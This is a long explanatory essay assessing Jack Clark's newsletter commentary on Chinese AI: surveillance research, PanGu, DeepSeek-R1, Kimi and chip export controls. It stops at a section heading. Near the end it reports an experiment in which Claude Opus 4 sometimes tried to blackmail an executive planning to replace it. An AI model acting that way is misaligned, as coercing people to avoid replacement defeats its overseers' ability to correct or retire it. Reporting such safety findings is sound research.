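# Jack Clark's commentary on Chinese AI, 2017 to 2025

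## Who is Jack Clark, and how did he first report on Chinese AI?

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and the author of *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter on AI research that he started in 2016. He has written about Chinese AI in it since at least 2017. His early items covered a national plan, image-recognition contests and camera surveillance. Later ones covered Chinese language models, from PanGu to DeepSeek's R1, and by 2025 he was arguing in Congress for limits on chip sales to China. The OECD's *Jack Clark*, a speaker biography from 2022, put the newsletter's readership at more than 25,000, and the ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, from 2026, puts it above 100,000 a week.

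Clark came to AI as a reporter. *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company* (Roush, 2016) describes his early career. He worked for ZDNet and as a freelancer, then spent 19 months at The Register covering data systems and cloud networks. In August 2014 he joined Bloomberg News, where he covered companies such as Oracle and Dell before switching to Google and AI coverage. He left in August 2016 to become OpenAI's strategy and communications director. Clark told his readers that the job "basically entails explaining AI to the world" and that he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He was still strategy and communications director in April 2018, according to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), and later became OpenAI's policy director.

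By August 2021 Clark was at Anthropic. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) lists that affiliation and urges governments to measure AI systems for themselves. He was Anthropic's head of policy until March 2026, when the company made him head of public benefit and leader of the new Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of powerful AI on society. Sarah Heck now runs public policy, including export controls. Clark still held the new post in September 2026, when Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) interviewed him for *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*.

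So everything he has published on China since August 2016 comes from an employee of an American AI lab with Chinese competitors. This is relevant to judging his commentary, and he did not hide it. The issue that opened with China's national plan also included a section of OpenAI news.

### How an *Import AI* item works

Clark says he writes the newsletter to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. A typical item opens with a headline and a wry line between ellipses. Clark then says who built what, how it works and how well it scored, usually quoting a sentence or two from the paper. He gives his own opinion in a paragraph headed "Why this matters" and links to the source. The 2017 issues were looser, mixing news and comment in short bursts. By late 2018 the opinion had its own paragraph, which makes it much easier to check the facts separately from his inferences.

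Most of the papers come from arXiv, a public server where researchers post their work, often before peer review. Someone who reads arXiv every week sees new methods and test scores within days, along with the institutions behind them. arXiv doesn't show whether a police bureau bought the system, how well it runs outside the laboratory, or what Chinese officials and engineers say to one another in Chinese. A correspondent in Beijing can ask about these things, and a translator can read a ministry's documents in the original, but Clark relied on English-language newspapers and think-tank summaries for his items on Chinese policy.

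A few terms recur in his writing on China. A model's *parameters* are the numbers it learns in training, and *tokens* are the pieces of text it learns from. *Compute* means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and also the chips that supply it. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, because its developer has published the parameters. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. *Export controls* here means the US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A *benchmark* is a shared test that different groups can use to compare their systems.

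### Issue 52 and the national AI plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. Within days, Clark led Issue 52 of *Import AI* with the plan and wrote that "AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment." AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, had beaten the South Korean master Lee Se-dol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, shocked the United States into spending heavily on science. Clark wrote that the two players' defeats had helped provoke the Chinese plan.

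The phrase "Sputnik moment" came from the New York Times. According to the Times wording reproduced in AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*, two professors who had advised the government called the event "a sort of Sputnik moment". Quartz pointed out that the Times did not name them. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) credited the idea to the Times. Clark linked to the Times story but presented the judgement as his own, without the qualifier "a sort of".

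The Wilson Center (2017) reported in June that the science minister, Wan Gang, had promised a national AI plan at the annual political meetings in March, two months before Ke Jie lost. Lee's defeat a year before Ke's could well have prompted officials to act, but Ke's can at most have sped up a plan already under way.

Clark summarized the plan itself in one sentence, as a call for more public and private investment with the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. The full text, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets out three stages.

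| Target year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's advanced countries | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

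The State Council also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that top talent fell far short of demand. It claimed a world lead in voice and visual recognition. It wanted AI to help the authorities "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", for the sake of social stability. Clark's Issue 52 included none of this, but it went out before Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania published their translation on August 1. The admission about chips matters a good deal for what Clark later argued, and someone who read only the newspaper accounts could easily have taken the plan for a description of Chinese strength.

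The rest of the item was Clark's opinion of US policy. He wrote that the United States "consistently cuts its own science funding", starts few large scientific projects and risks giving up its technical lead in some areas. He gave no budget figure, and both links under the item go to coverage of the Chinese plan.

Two more Chinese stories ran in the same issue. SenseTime, a Hong Kong facial-recognition company, had raised $410 million, reportedly the largest AI funding round to date. Clark compared this with $102 million for Canada's Element AI and $100 million for Sentient. He named customers such as China Mobile and Huawei, and recommended looking at SenseTime's "liveness detection", which stops people from fooling a camera with a printed photograph. In 2017 he treated all this as a business story and did not mention surveillance.

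The other was ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs using 1,000 categories. Chinese teams, Clark reported, had won two of the three main categories, and the best classification error had fallen to 2.25%, from around 15% in 2012. (An error means that the right label is missing from the program's five best guesses.) The figure is correct. The nationality is less clear-cut, as the results published by the organisers, Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, make plain:

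- The classification winners came from Momenta, a Chinese self-driving startup, and the University of Oxford.
- The team that won at localisation (finding where in the picture the object is) had seven members from the National University of Singapore and two from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360.
- Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology won object detection together with Imperial College London.
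- Imperial and the University of Sydney took the video task.

Every winning team with a Chinese member was a joint team. The entry that most clearly belonged to the Chinese state came from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and finished second in classification, with an error of 2.48%. Clark did not mention it, though it was relevant to his later writing. He did quote the winners on their hardware. They had trained one of their networks in 20 hours on 64 graphics processors from Nvidia, an American company.

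He also cautioned that many organisations probably test themselves on ImageNet in private and enter the contest only when publicity helps them, as it had helped the startup Clarifai in 2013. The organisers' counts fit that explanation, since entries fell from 172 in 2016 to 115 in 2017. Winning therefore depended partly on who entered. When he referred back to the contest in later issues of the newsletter, he left out this caveat and wrote that Chinese startups had "dominated" it and Chinese teams "swept" it.

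### Surveillance research

From 2018 on, several of Clark's items on Chinese AI concerned software that watches people. In Issue 117 of *Import AI* (October 2018), he described a Mandarin lip-reading dataset from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huazhong University of Science and Technology. It held 745,187 clips from Chinese television, covering 1,000 words and more than 2,000 speakers. *LRW-1000* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the dataset, gives 718,018 clips in its current version. Systems that had reached 90% on easier datasets did badly on this one. The best of three had the right word among its top five guesses 63.5% of the time.

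The researchers had suggested uses such as aids for deaf people and the analysis of silent films. Clark took the mention of silent films as a hint at surveillance, which is possible but is his own interpretation. He ended with the more original idea that one might track a country's interest in AI by counting the datasets built in its language.

Clark's bluntest warning in that issue was in response to a paper from India. The paper described a tool for searching CCTV footage by a person's height, clothing colour and gender, which found 28 of 41 people. Clark wrote that AI would radically change how governments relate to their citizens by giving governments new means of surveillance and control.

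His main example became person re-identification, or re-ID, the task of recognising the same person in images from different cameras. An operator supplies one picture, the query, and the system searches a gallery of pictures from elsewhere. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and it is trained to produce similar lists for the same person and different lists for different people. The system then ranks the gallery by how close each picture's list is to the query's. Clothing, build and gait can all help, so the system doesn't need a clear view of the face. In 2021 Clark summarised a survey of the field from Sichuan University in *Import AI 271* and called re-ID "one of the scarier applications of AI". He gave cost as the reason, since the cameras are already up and re-ID lets cheap software follow people from one to the next.

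Two issues later he turned to how well the technology works in bad conditions. In *Benchmarks for Corruption Invariant Person Re-identification*, Chen, Wang and Zheng (2021), from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, tested 21 existing re-ID methods on five standard datasets. They damaged the images in 20 ways, including rain, frost, blur and noise, each at five strengths. Scores dropped sharply, and a good result on clean images did not predict a good result on damaged ones. Clark reported this accurately but left out a finding more relevant to his question of how real the progress was. Methods that coped with damaged images also transferred better to a dataset from a different set of cameras (a correlation of 0.97), while scores on clean images were only weakly correlated with transfer (0.22). A police force that chose a system by its clean-image scores could therefore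 find that it performs badly on its own cameras.

In the same item of *Import AI 273*, Clark remarked that surveillance papers rarely discuss the impact of surveillance, and that this was "especially true of papers coming from Chinese institutions". He gave no count. He credited this paper as an exception because its authors acknowledged that much re-ID data is collected without consent.

In issue 271, Clark covered a paper on fooling image classifiers that listed authors from eleven institutions, including the Army Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He inferred from this that the PLA had "a strong interest" in breaking such systems. That may be true, as it presumably is of most large militaries, but a single affiliation on a list that also included universities in Canada and South Korea is weak evidence for it.

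By 2025 Clark's language had become harsher. In *Import AI 419*, he described CrowdTrack, a Fudan University dataset for tracking many pedestrians at once, under the tag "Turnkey authoritarianism via AI". It has 33 videos, about 40,000 frames and more than 5,000 individual paths. Some of the footage comes from building sites, where helmets and identical workwear make people harder to tell apart. Clark argued that police states used to need huge numbers of people to watch the population, and that AI lets them do it cheaply. That seems right, but the dataset is better evidence of what software still found hard, and Clark also noted that systems had trouble with fast-moving crowds.

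### Did his selection distort the picture?

A newsletter writer picks a handful of papers a week out of thousands. If the Chinese papers he picks are often about surveillance, readers may conclude that Chinese AI researchers mostly work on surveillance.

The best check comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) trained software to identify the task a paper addresses and ran it on English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019. They counted six tasks as surveillance, including face recognition, re-ID and crowd counting. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 36% of the surveillance papers in 2015 and 42% in 2019. Their share of re-ID papers was 56% over the whole period and close to two-thirds by 2019.

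Clark was right, then, to treat re-ID as a field led from China. He had measured it himself. Clark, Miller and Gelles (2021), in *Measuring AI Development*, took up something like his 2018 idea of tracking a country's interests by counting what its researchers produce. Working from a cluster of 3,282 re-ID papers linked by citations, they found that China accounted for 58% of the authors' country affiliations, against 27% for AI research as a whole. In speaker recognition, which picks out a person by voice and is just as useful to an intelligence service, the United States had 24% and China 22%. (The two CSET studies are not fully independent of each other or of Clark, who was a non-resident fellow at CSET.)

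But Acharya and colleagues found that only 6% of Chinese computer-vision papers dealt with surveillance. This was close to the world average, above the 4% in the United States and the European Union but below the 7 to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China published so many surveillance papers mainly because it published so many AI papers and because 39% of those were on computer vision, compared with 30% elsewhere. The method misses Chinese-language work, which would probably raise China's share of the world total, and it doesn't measure how many cameras are on the streets.

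So a reader who knew Chinese vision research only from Clark's items on lip-reading, re-ID and crowd tracking would correctly identify the leading country but misjudge its researchers' priorities. It is hard to say how many readers were in that position, because Clark also covered other Chinese work. The issue with the damaged-image study included a Baidu program for spotting objects on mobile phones and a paper from Huawei and two Canadian universities on the licensing of training data. The distortion came less from his choice of papers than from leaving out how much of Chinese vision research concerned surveillance. Clark had figures for China's share of re-ID research, and from January 2022 he could have added that surveillance made up about one in seventeen Chinese vision papers.

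### Chinese AI governance

That same month he also wrote about the Chinese state as a regulator. In *Import AI 279*, Clark (2022) used a summary by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to describe the work of three bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China had issued 30 rules for the algorithms that recommend content online, plus a three-year roadmap for governing other algorithms. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had published a white paper on trustworthy AI, which Clark thought was similar to what regulators elsewhere were producing. The Ministry of Science and Technology had issued guidelines on ethics reviews inside universities and companies, and some general ethical norms.

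The recommendation rules impressed him most. He compared them to a Western government publishing specific rules for Facebook's recommendation engine, and complained that the West had done little to govern technology. He concluded that China had "a good chance of defining what ambitious, applied tech regulation looks like."

This is far from turnkey authoritarianism, and it is evidence that Clark did not write about China only as a threat. But his account is a little too generous. He did not mention that the Cyberspace Administration is China's internet censor as well as its regulator of algorithms, so a rule about what a feed may recommend is partly a rule about what people may read. He was also less careful than Sheehan, who wrote in the passage Clark quoted that China would be running some of the world's largest regulatory experiments *if* the agency followed through on its requirements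 for transparency and explainability.

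## What did he say about Chinese language models, from PanGu to DeepSeek?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, wrote fluent English and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Several Chinese labs set out to build something similar, and Clark covered their work in the newsletter.

### M6 and PanGu-α

In *Import AI 239*, Clark described M6 (March 2021), a model from Alibaba and Tsinghua University that handles both images and text. Its developers used about 60 million images and 292 gigabytes of text, and trained versions with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. Clark noticed that they mostly published scores for the smaller one, and that they had built it on training code from Nvidia. He took M6 as a sign that Chinese AI organisations were maturing. He also wondered whether Tsinghua students would get to use it or only Alibaba's researchers.

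Clark ended by complaining that the M6 paper did not discuss bias or ethics. He called this typical of Chinese research organisations and asked readers to send counterexamples. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and found that half of the projects discussed ethics or governance. One was M6-10T, a successor to M6, whose developers described filtering hate speech and pornography out of the training data, admitted that some probably remained, and recommended limits on access. Nearly all of the 26 models came out after Clark's item, so he may have been right about the papers he had seen by then, but his description of Chinese labs soon stopped being true.

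Eight issues later, in *Import AI 247*, Clark wrote, "Finally, China trains its own GPT3." The model was PanGu-α, which Huawei and several partners had trained on 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text and which had 207 billion parameters. Clark called it equivalent to GPT-3 in parameters but added that the team had trained it "on way fewer tokens". That caveat weakens the headline, because a large model trained on relatively little text leaves much of its capacity unused.

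The usual estimate of training compute makes this concrete. For each token, a model of this kind does about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens:

- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations
- PanGu-α: 6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²² operations

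On these numbers, PanGu-α had about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. The figure of 40 billion tokens comes from Ding and Xiao, who cite PanGu-α as an example of a Chinese model that suffered from a shortage of compute. VentureBeat reported the same figure in *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3*.

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), the original paper, is less clear and gives no total token count in its text. Its table of settings lists 130,000 training steps with 2,048 sequences each and another 130,000 with 1,024, and every sequence is 1,024 tokens long. This comes to 409 billion tokens, which would put PanGu-α above GPT-3 in compute. A second table, on how often the model went through each source of text, implies more than 300 billion. Perhaps both tables describe a planned run that the team cut short. Zeng and colleagues say that their models were "still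 under-trained" and that the error was still falling at the end, which fits the lower figure better but isn't conclusive. If the tables are right, Clark's headline was fair and his caveat was wrong.

He was less careful about the results. He wrote that PanGu, much like GPT-3, did "extraordinarily well" on a range of Chinese tests. But Zeng and colleagues ran those tests only on versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. For the big model, they published a measure of how well it predicts text and some writing samples, and they conceded that its longer answers contained repetitive or illogical sentences. The 13-billion-parameter version's results were not extraordinary. On one reading-comprehension test, with worked examples in the prompt, it gave the exact answer 9.76% of the time. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 46%, compared with 51% for the smaller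 version and a third for guessing.

China did get a model on GPT-3's level soon afterwards. According to Ding and Xiao, the server maker Inspur matched GPT-3's training compute in October 2021 with Yuan 1.0. By July 2022 a group at Tsinghua had trained GLM-130B on more than 400 billion tokens, half of them English. Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B* reports a score slightly above GPT-3's on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in English. Taking the lower token count, Clark's headline was about half a year early by compute and more than a year early by English test scores. Other English-language coverage was less accurate. In the summer of 2021, it hailed WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, as the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao point out that WuDao 2.0 was a family of separate models and that no paper clearly described the giant one.

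*PanGu-Σ* (2023) describes Huawei's successor to PanGu-α, which started from that model's parameters and was trained on 329 billion tokens using only 512 of the company's own Ascend chips. In Issue 409 (2025), Clark covered Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters and was trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. (He gave the total as 12.3 trillion tokens, but the three training stages he listed add up to 13.2 trillion.) By the formula above, that training took about 10²⁵ operations, some 200 times PanGu-α's total on the lower count. Clark judged the model good but not world-leading, which matches the mixed scores he reported, and he saw it as a sign that a Chinese "stack" of chips and software was separating from the Western one. Training without Nvidia's processors had been rare in the early years, when it was explicitly reported for only three of Ding and Xiao's 26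 projects.

### ByteDance and DeepSeek-V2

In *Import AI 363*, Clark (2024) discussed MegaScale, software that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Peking University had built for training one model on a very large number of processors at once. They had used it to train a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs. Training on "More Than 10,000 GPUs", the scale given in the subtitle of *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), is hard because the processors constantly have to wait for one another's results and, with so many of them, some are always breaking down.

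ByteDance reached 55.2% "model FLOPs utilization", which Clark explained as keeping the GPUs busy more than half the time. That isn't quite right. The figure compares the useful arithmetic the chips did with the most they could do in theory, so a chip can be constantly busy and still have a low score. Nvidia's A100, a chip of the generation ByteDance was using, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. At 55.2% of that rate, 12,288 A100s would complete GPT-3's training in about 41 hours.

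Clark concluded that some Chinese companies were operating "within order of magnitude scales" of some leading American ones, despite export controls. This was sensible but loose, because an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and PanGu-α would have passed the same test against GPT-3 in 2021. He also gave no American figure for comparison. MegaScale is evidence about ByteDance's engineering and its stock of chips, but it doesn't show that ByteDance had a good model.

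In May 2024, in *Import AI 372*, Clark reported on DeepSeek-V2, a model from the Hangzhou startup DeepSeek. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model with 236 billion parameters, but it uses only 21 billion of them on any one token. Each of its expert layers contains many small sub-networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Running the model requires enough memory for all 236 billion parameters, but the amount of arithmetic is closer to that of a model with 21 billion.

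Clark also singled out *multi-head latent attention*, which saves memory while the model is writing. A language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key for measuring how relevant that token is and a value holding the information to pass on. Each attention head, one of the parallel units that make the comparisons, has its own keys and values. The store grows with every token and every user, and it often limits how many people a GPU can serve. DeepSeek's model compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one shorter list, stores only that, and recovers what each head needs from it. Suppose a layer has 100 heads and each key and each value is 100 numbers long. The ordinary method stores 20,000 numbers per token in that layer, while a shared list of 500 would take one-fortieth of the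 space.

The compute formula works for V2 too, if only the active parameters count.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1 |
| PanGu-α (2021), lower count | 207 billion | 40 billion | 5.0 × 10²² | 0.16 |
| GLM-130B (2022) | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.0 |
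| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 34 |

Clark called V2 significantly more efficient than other models in its class, and a comparison with Llama 3 supports him. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, using about six times V2's compute, yet V2 scored slightly higher on a hard maths test, 43.6% to 42.2%. Clark also called V2 "the best coding model in its class" in his headline, but the item below it includes no coding score.

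He concluded more broadly that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models", as it already was for electric cars and drones. He wrote this eight months before DeepSeek became widely known, and it has held up as well as anything he has said about Chinese AI. By July 2026, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Xi Jinping was publicly committing China's AI industry to open source and to spreading its models around the world.

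### How DeepSeek made R1

Clark gave DeepSeek-R1 the lead headline in *Import AI 397*, the 27 January 2025 issue of his newsletter. R1 was an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. o1 had shown that writing out steps, called a *chain of thought*, makes a model better at hard problems but uses more compute each time it runs. Clark wrote that R1 challenged the idea of a significant Western lead.

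R1 began as DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with roughly 700 billion parameters. DeepSeek then proceeded in stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3 on a small number of long, worked-out solutions, so that the model would start from a readable style of reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on maths, coding, science and logic problems with clear answers. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.
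3. It had the resulting model write out new training examples, and added material on writing, role-play and other general tasks.
4. It went back to V3 and fine-tuned it on this new collection, passing through it twice.
5. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning on a wider range of requests, a step missing from Clark's summary.

The reinforcement learning uses a method called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward *r*. An answer's advantage is (*r* − group mean reward) ÷ group standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO works without a second large network to estimate how well an attempt is going, and nobody has to mark the individual steps.

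Clark also left out R1-Zero, a sister model trained without the worked-out solutions. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *On DeepSeek's r1*, DeepSeek trained it from V3 by reinforcement learning alone, so the first stage isn't strictly necessary. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek added the other stages largely to fix this.

Clark was most interested in a side experiment, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 samples it had collected with R1. He wrote "tokens" instead of "samples" in his headline, which makes the result look far more impressive, since one chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens. With this method, called distillation, the smaller models needed no reinforcement learning of their own. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a maths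 benchmark and came close to it on competitive programming.

### Was proliferation "guaranteed"?

Clark argued that if fewer than a million samples can turn an ordinary model into a reasoner, anyone who wants to control the technology has to guard those samples as well as the chips and electricity. OpenAI had tried to do this by hiding o1's chains of thought. But anyone could download R1 for free and generate as many samples as they liked, and DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement-learning recipe. He concluded that "all these forms of control have become moot" and that capabilities worldwide had taken "a one-way ratchet forward". In the issue's headline, he wrote that DeepSeek meant AI proliferation was "guaranteed".

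Two weeks later, in *Import AI 399*, Clark (2025) reported that the startup Prime Intellect had "proved this out" by using R1 to build SYNTHETIC-1, a free set of 1.4 million reasoning tasks, including 777,000 in maths and 144,000 in coding. This confirmed half of his prediction, that people would use R1 to generate data, but he had no results yet from any model trained on the dataset.

Better evidence in the same issue came from s1, a model built by Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations. The researchers started with 59,029 questions and removed any that either of two existing Qwen models could answer, which left about 24,000. They then picked 1,000 across different subjects, favouring those that needed long reasoning. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen on these took about seven hours of GPU time and improved it considerably in maths and science. Selection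 mattered a lot, as the model did worse when they chose 1,000 questions at random, only for variety or only for length.

This supports Clark's claim about cost, and suggests that 800,000 samples was far more than necessary for a useful gain. But by Clark's own account, s1 did not approach R1 or o1. Its chains of thought also came from Google's Gemini. If researchers could get what they needed from an American company's paid service, then R1 was less of a turning point than he had claimed, because reasoning ability had already begun to spread before its release.

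Other groups repeated the reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes work from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which a 7-billion-parameter model developed long chains of thought and self-correction after training on only 8,000 maths problems. The researchers released it two days before Clark's issue on R1. Open-Reasoner-Zero followed in February, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* lists it as the first R1-style run with both data and code made public.

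All of these projects began with a strong base model that someone else had paid for. Clark acknowledged this when he wrote that making a powerful reasoner is "kind of easy (if you have a good model to start with)". Building that base model accounts for most of the expense. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, but Gregory Allen stressed in his *Written Testimony* to the House science committee that this left out hundreds of earlier experiments and everything that came after pretraining. A country or company without the chips for such a run depends on Alibaba, Meta or DeepSeek continuing to give models away.

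Running the models takes chips as well. The safety researcher Jesse Hoogland had argued in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, much like Clark, that hardware restrictions were becoming much less viable. A commenter replied that even if everybody has the best models, some will have far more hardware to run them on, and that extra thinking helps in many domains. I find no good answer to this in Clark's item, and the objection applies especially to reasoning models, because they get better the longer they run.

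So Clark was right that reasoning would spread quickly and cheaply, and that nobody could reverse it. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same point that July when he delayed an open model, saying that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back." But "moot" was too strong. Hiding chains of thought had lost most of its value, but control over chips still affected who could train the next base model and who could run it at scale. Clark argued for chip export controls later that year.

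More recent evidence supports Clark on the speed of the spread. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes results from a September 2026 test by Anthropic, Clark's employer, on 100 software-attack tasks. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of its trials, compared with 6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The older models GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had never done so. The test doesn't show how much of GLM-5.3's performance comes from distillation.

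### Kimi K2

Clark was much calmer six months after R1, when the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. In *Import AI 421*, Clark (2025) called it the most powerful open-weight model available and compared it with Claude 4 Opus, his own company's product:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 65.8 | 72.5 |
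| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| Tau2-bench (using tools) | 66.1 | 67.6 |

He gave most weight to SWE-bench, where Claude's lead was largest, though he printed the other scores too. On that benchmark K2 was behind Anthropic's best model but well ahead of OpenAI's recent GPT-4.1, which scored 54.6. Clark placed K2 "a few months behind the US frontier", as DeepSeek had been. He said this was not a disaster for American competitiveness, but that it was worth watching how many people used the model. Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* noted that K2 had already overtaken xAI's new Grok 4 in usage on OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many models.

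His estimate of the gap has held up. When Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described China as rapidly erasing America's lead. Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed. In *On Kimi K3*, he thought K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and that distillation from Claude explained part of its performance, but nowhere near all of it. On a preliminary, unofficial version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, K3 fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

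The hardware shortage also persisted. Clark had quoted Moonshot's apology for K2's slowness, in which the company promised to "BUY MORE MACHINES!" A year later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

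## Why did he argue for chip export controls, and do the objections succeed?

American policy was partly responsible for Moonshot's lack of machines. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from the equipment and software for making them. It also limited what US citizens could do for Chinese chip projects, and it added 31 companies to a trade blacklist, according to ISDP (2023), a Swedish research institute. The first rule applied only to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower links but nearly the same arithmetic speed as its banned H100. In October 2023 the government closed this gap by basing the rule mainly on computing performance, as ICLE, an American law-and-economics centre, explains. Nvidia then made the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic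 but has fast memory. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on H800s.

### From "chiplomacy" to advocacy

Clark first wrote about chips as an observer. "Chiplomacy" was his word for the use of chips in relations between states, and PanGu-α was an early example because Huawei had trained it on its own processors. When the 2022 export controls came out, Clark (2022) covered them in three sentences in *Import AI 307*, under the line "What CHIPLOMACY looks like". He recommended an analysis by Gregory Allen, described the measures as designed to "destroy China's burgeoning chip industry", and told readers to expect a response from Beijing, but he did not say whether he agreed with the policy.

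By the summer of 2024, Clark was saying that the controls were working. In *Import AI 382*, he described ChipExpert, a chip-design assistant that researchers in Nanjing had made by training Meta's Llama 3 on about 5 billion more tokens and 70,000 questions and answers. He wrote that the controls had made it "far harder" for China to train models near GPT-4's level, so Chinese developers would adapt free American ones, using Llama 3 as a substitute for the compute they couldn't buy. He was right about the substitution, but it is a problem for his later advocacy, since chip controls don't stop Chinese developers from downloading a model. His claim about GPT-4 soon looked wrong, because DeepSeek released V3 that December.

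One issue earlier, Clark had discussed "Chips for Peace", a more cooperative proposal from his former colleague Cullen O'Keefe. Under it, the leading states would regulate their own AI, share its benefits and stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. O'Keefe thought it would be much weaker without China. Clark liked the direction but doubted that countries expecting AI to decide the fate of nations would accept "safe" exports from states that kept the means of production. The same doubt applies to the policy he took to Congress the next year, which offered China nothing in return.

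### The case he put to Congress

On 25 June 2025 Clark testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. His written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), and his spoken answers in the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Someone could build "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027.
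2. AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so AI from an authoritarian state will be authoritarian whatever its engineers want.
3. Powerful AI brings risks of misuse and accident that the United States can manage at home but not in China.
4. Compute largely determines who builds it. The competition "fundamentally runs on compute", he told the committee.
5. Chip controls have already held China back, and would do more with fewer loopholes.

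He concluded that Congress should keep and strengthen the controls and restrict exports of certain model weights. He also asked for more federal testing of AI models and faster government adoption of AI.

He had some evidence for the second premise. Anthropic had asked the updated R1 to act as an online content moderator, with minimal instructions, and its ratings followed known Chinese restrictions. R1 was also harsher on posts that criticised human-rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. This is a real finding about one model, but Clark's word "inescapably" goes too far, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model. The American company Perplexity had already published a version of R1 with much of the censorship trained out.

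The third premise is weaker. Clark illustrated it with an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, working at a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The experiment supports his claim that the risk exists but provides no evidence about China, since Claude is an American model and he said that models from every major lab behaved similarly. When Representative Neal Dunn asked whether to worry, Clark justified the contrast with China by saying that American companies publish this kind of research, so the public would hear about such behaviour in American models but not in Chinese ones.

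### Anthropic's tests of R1

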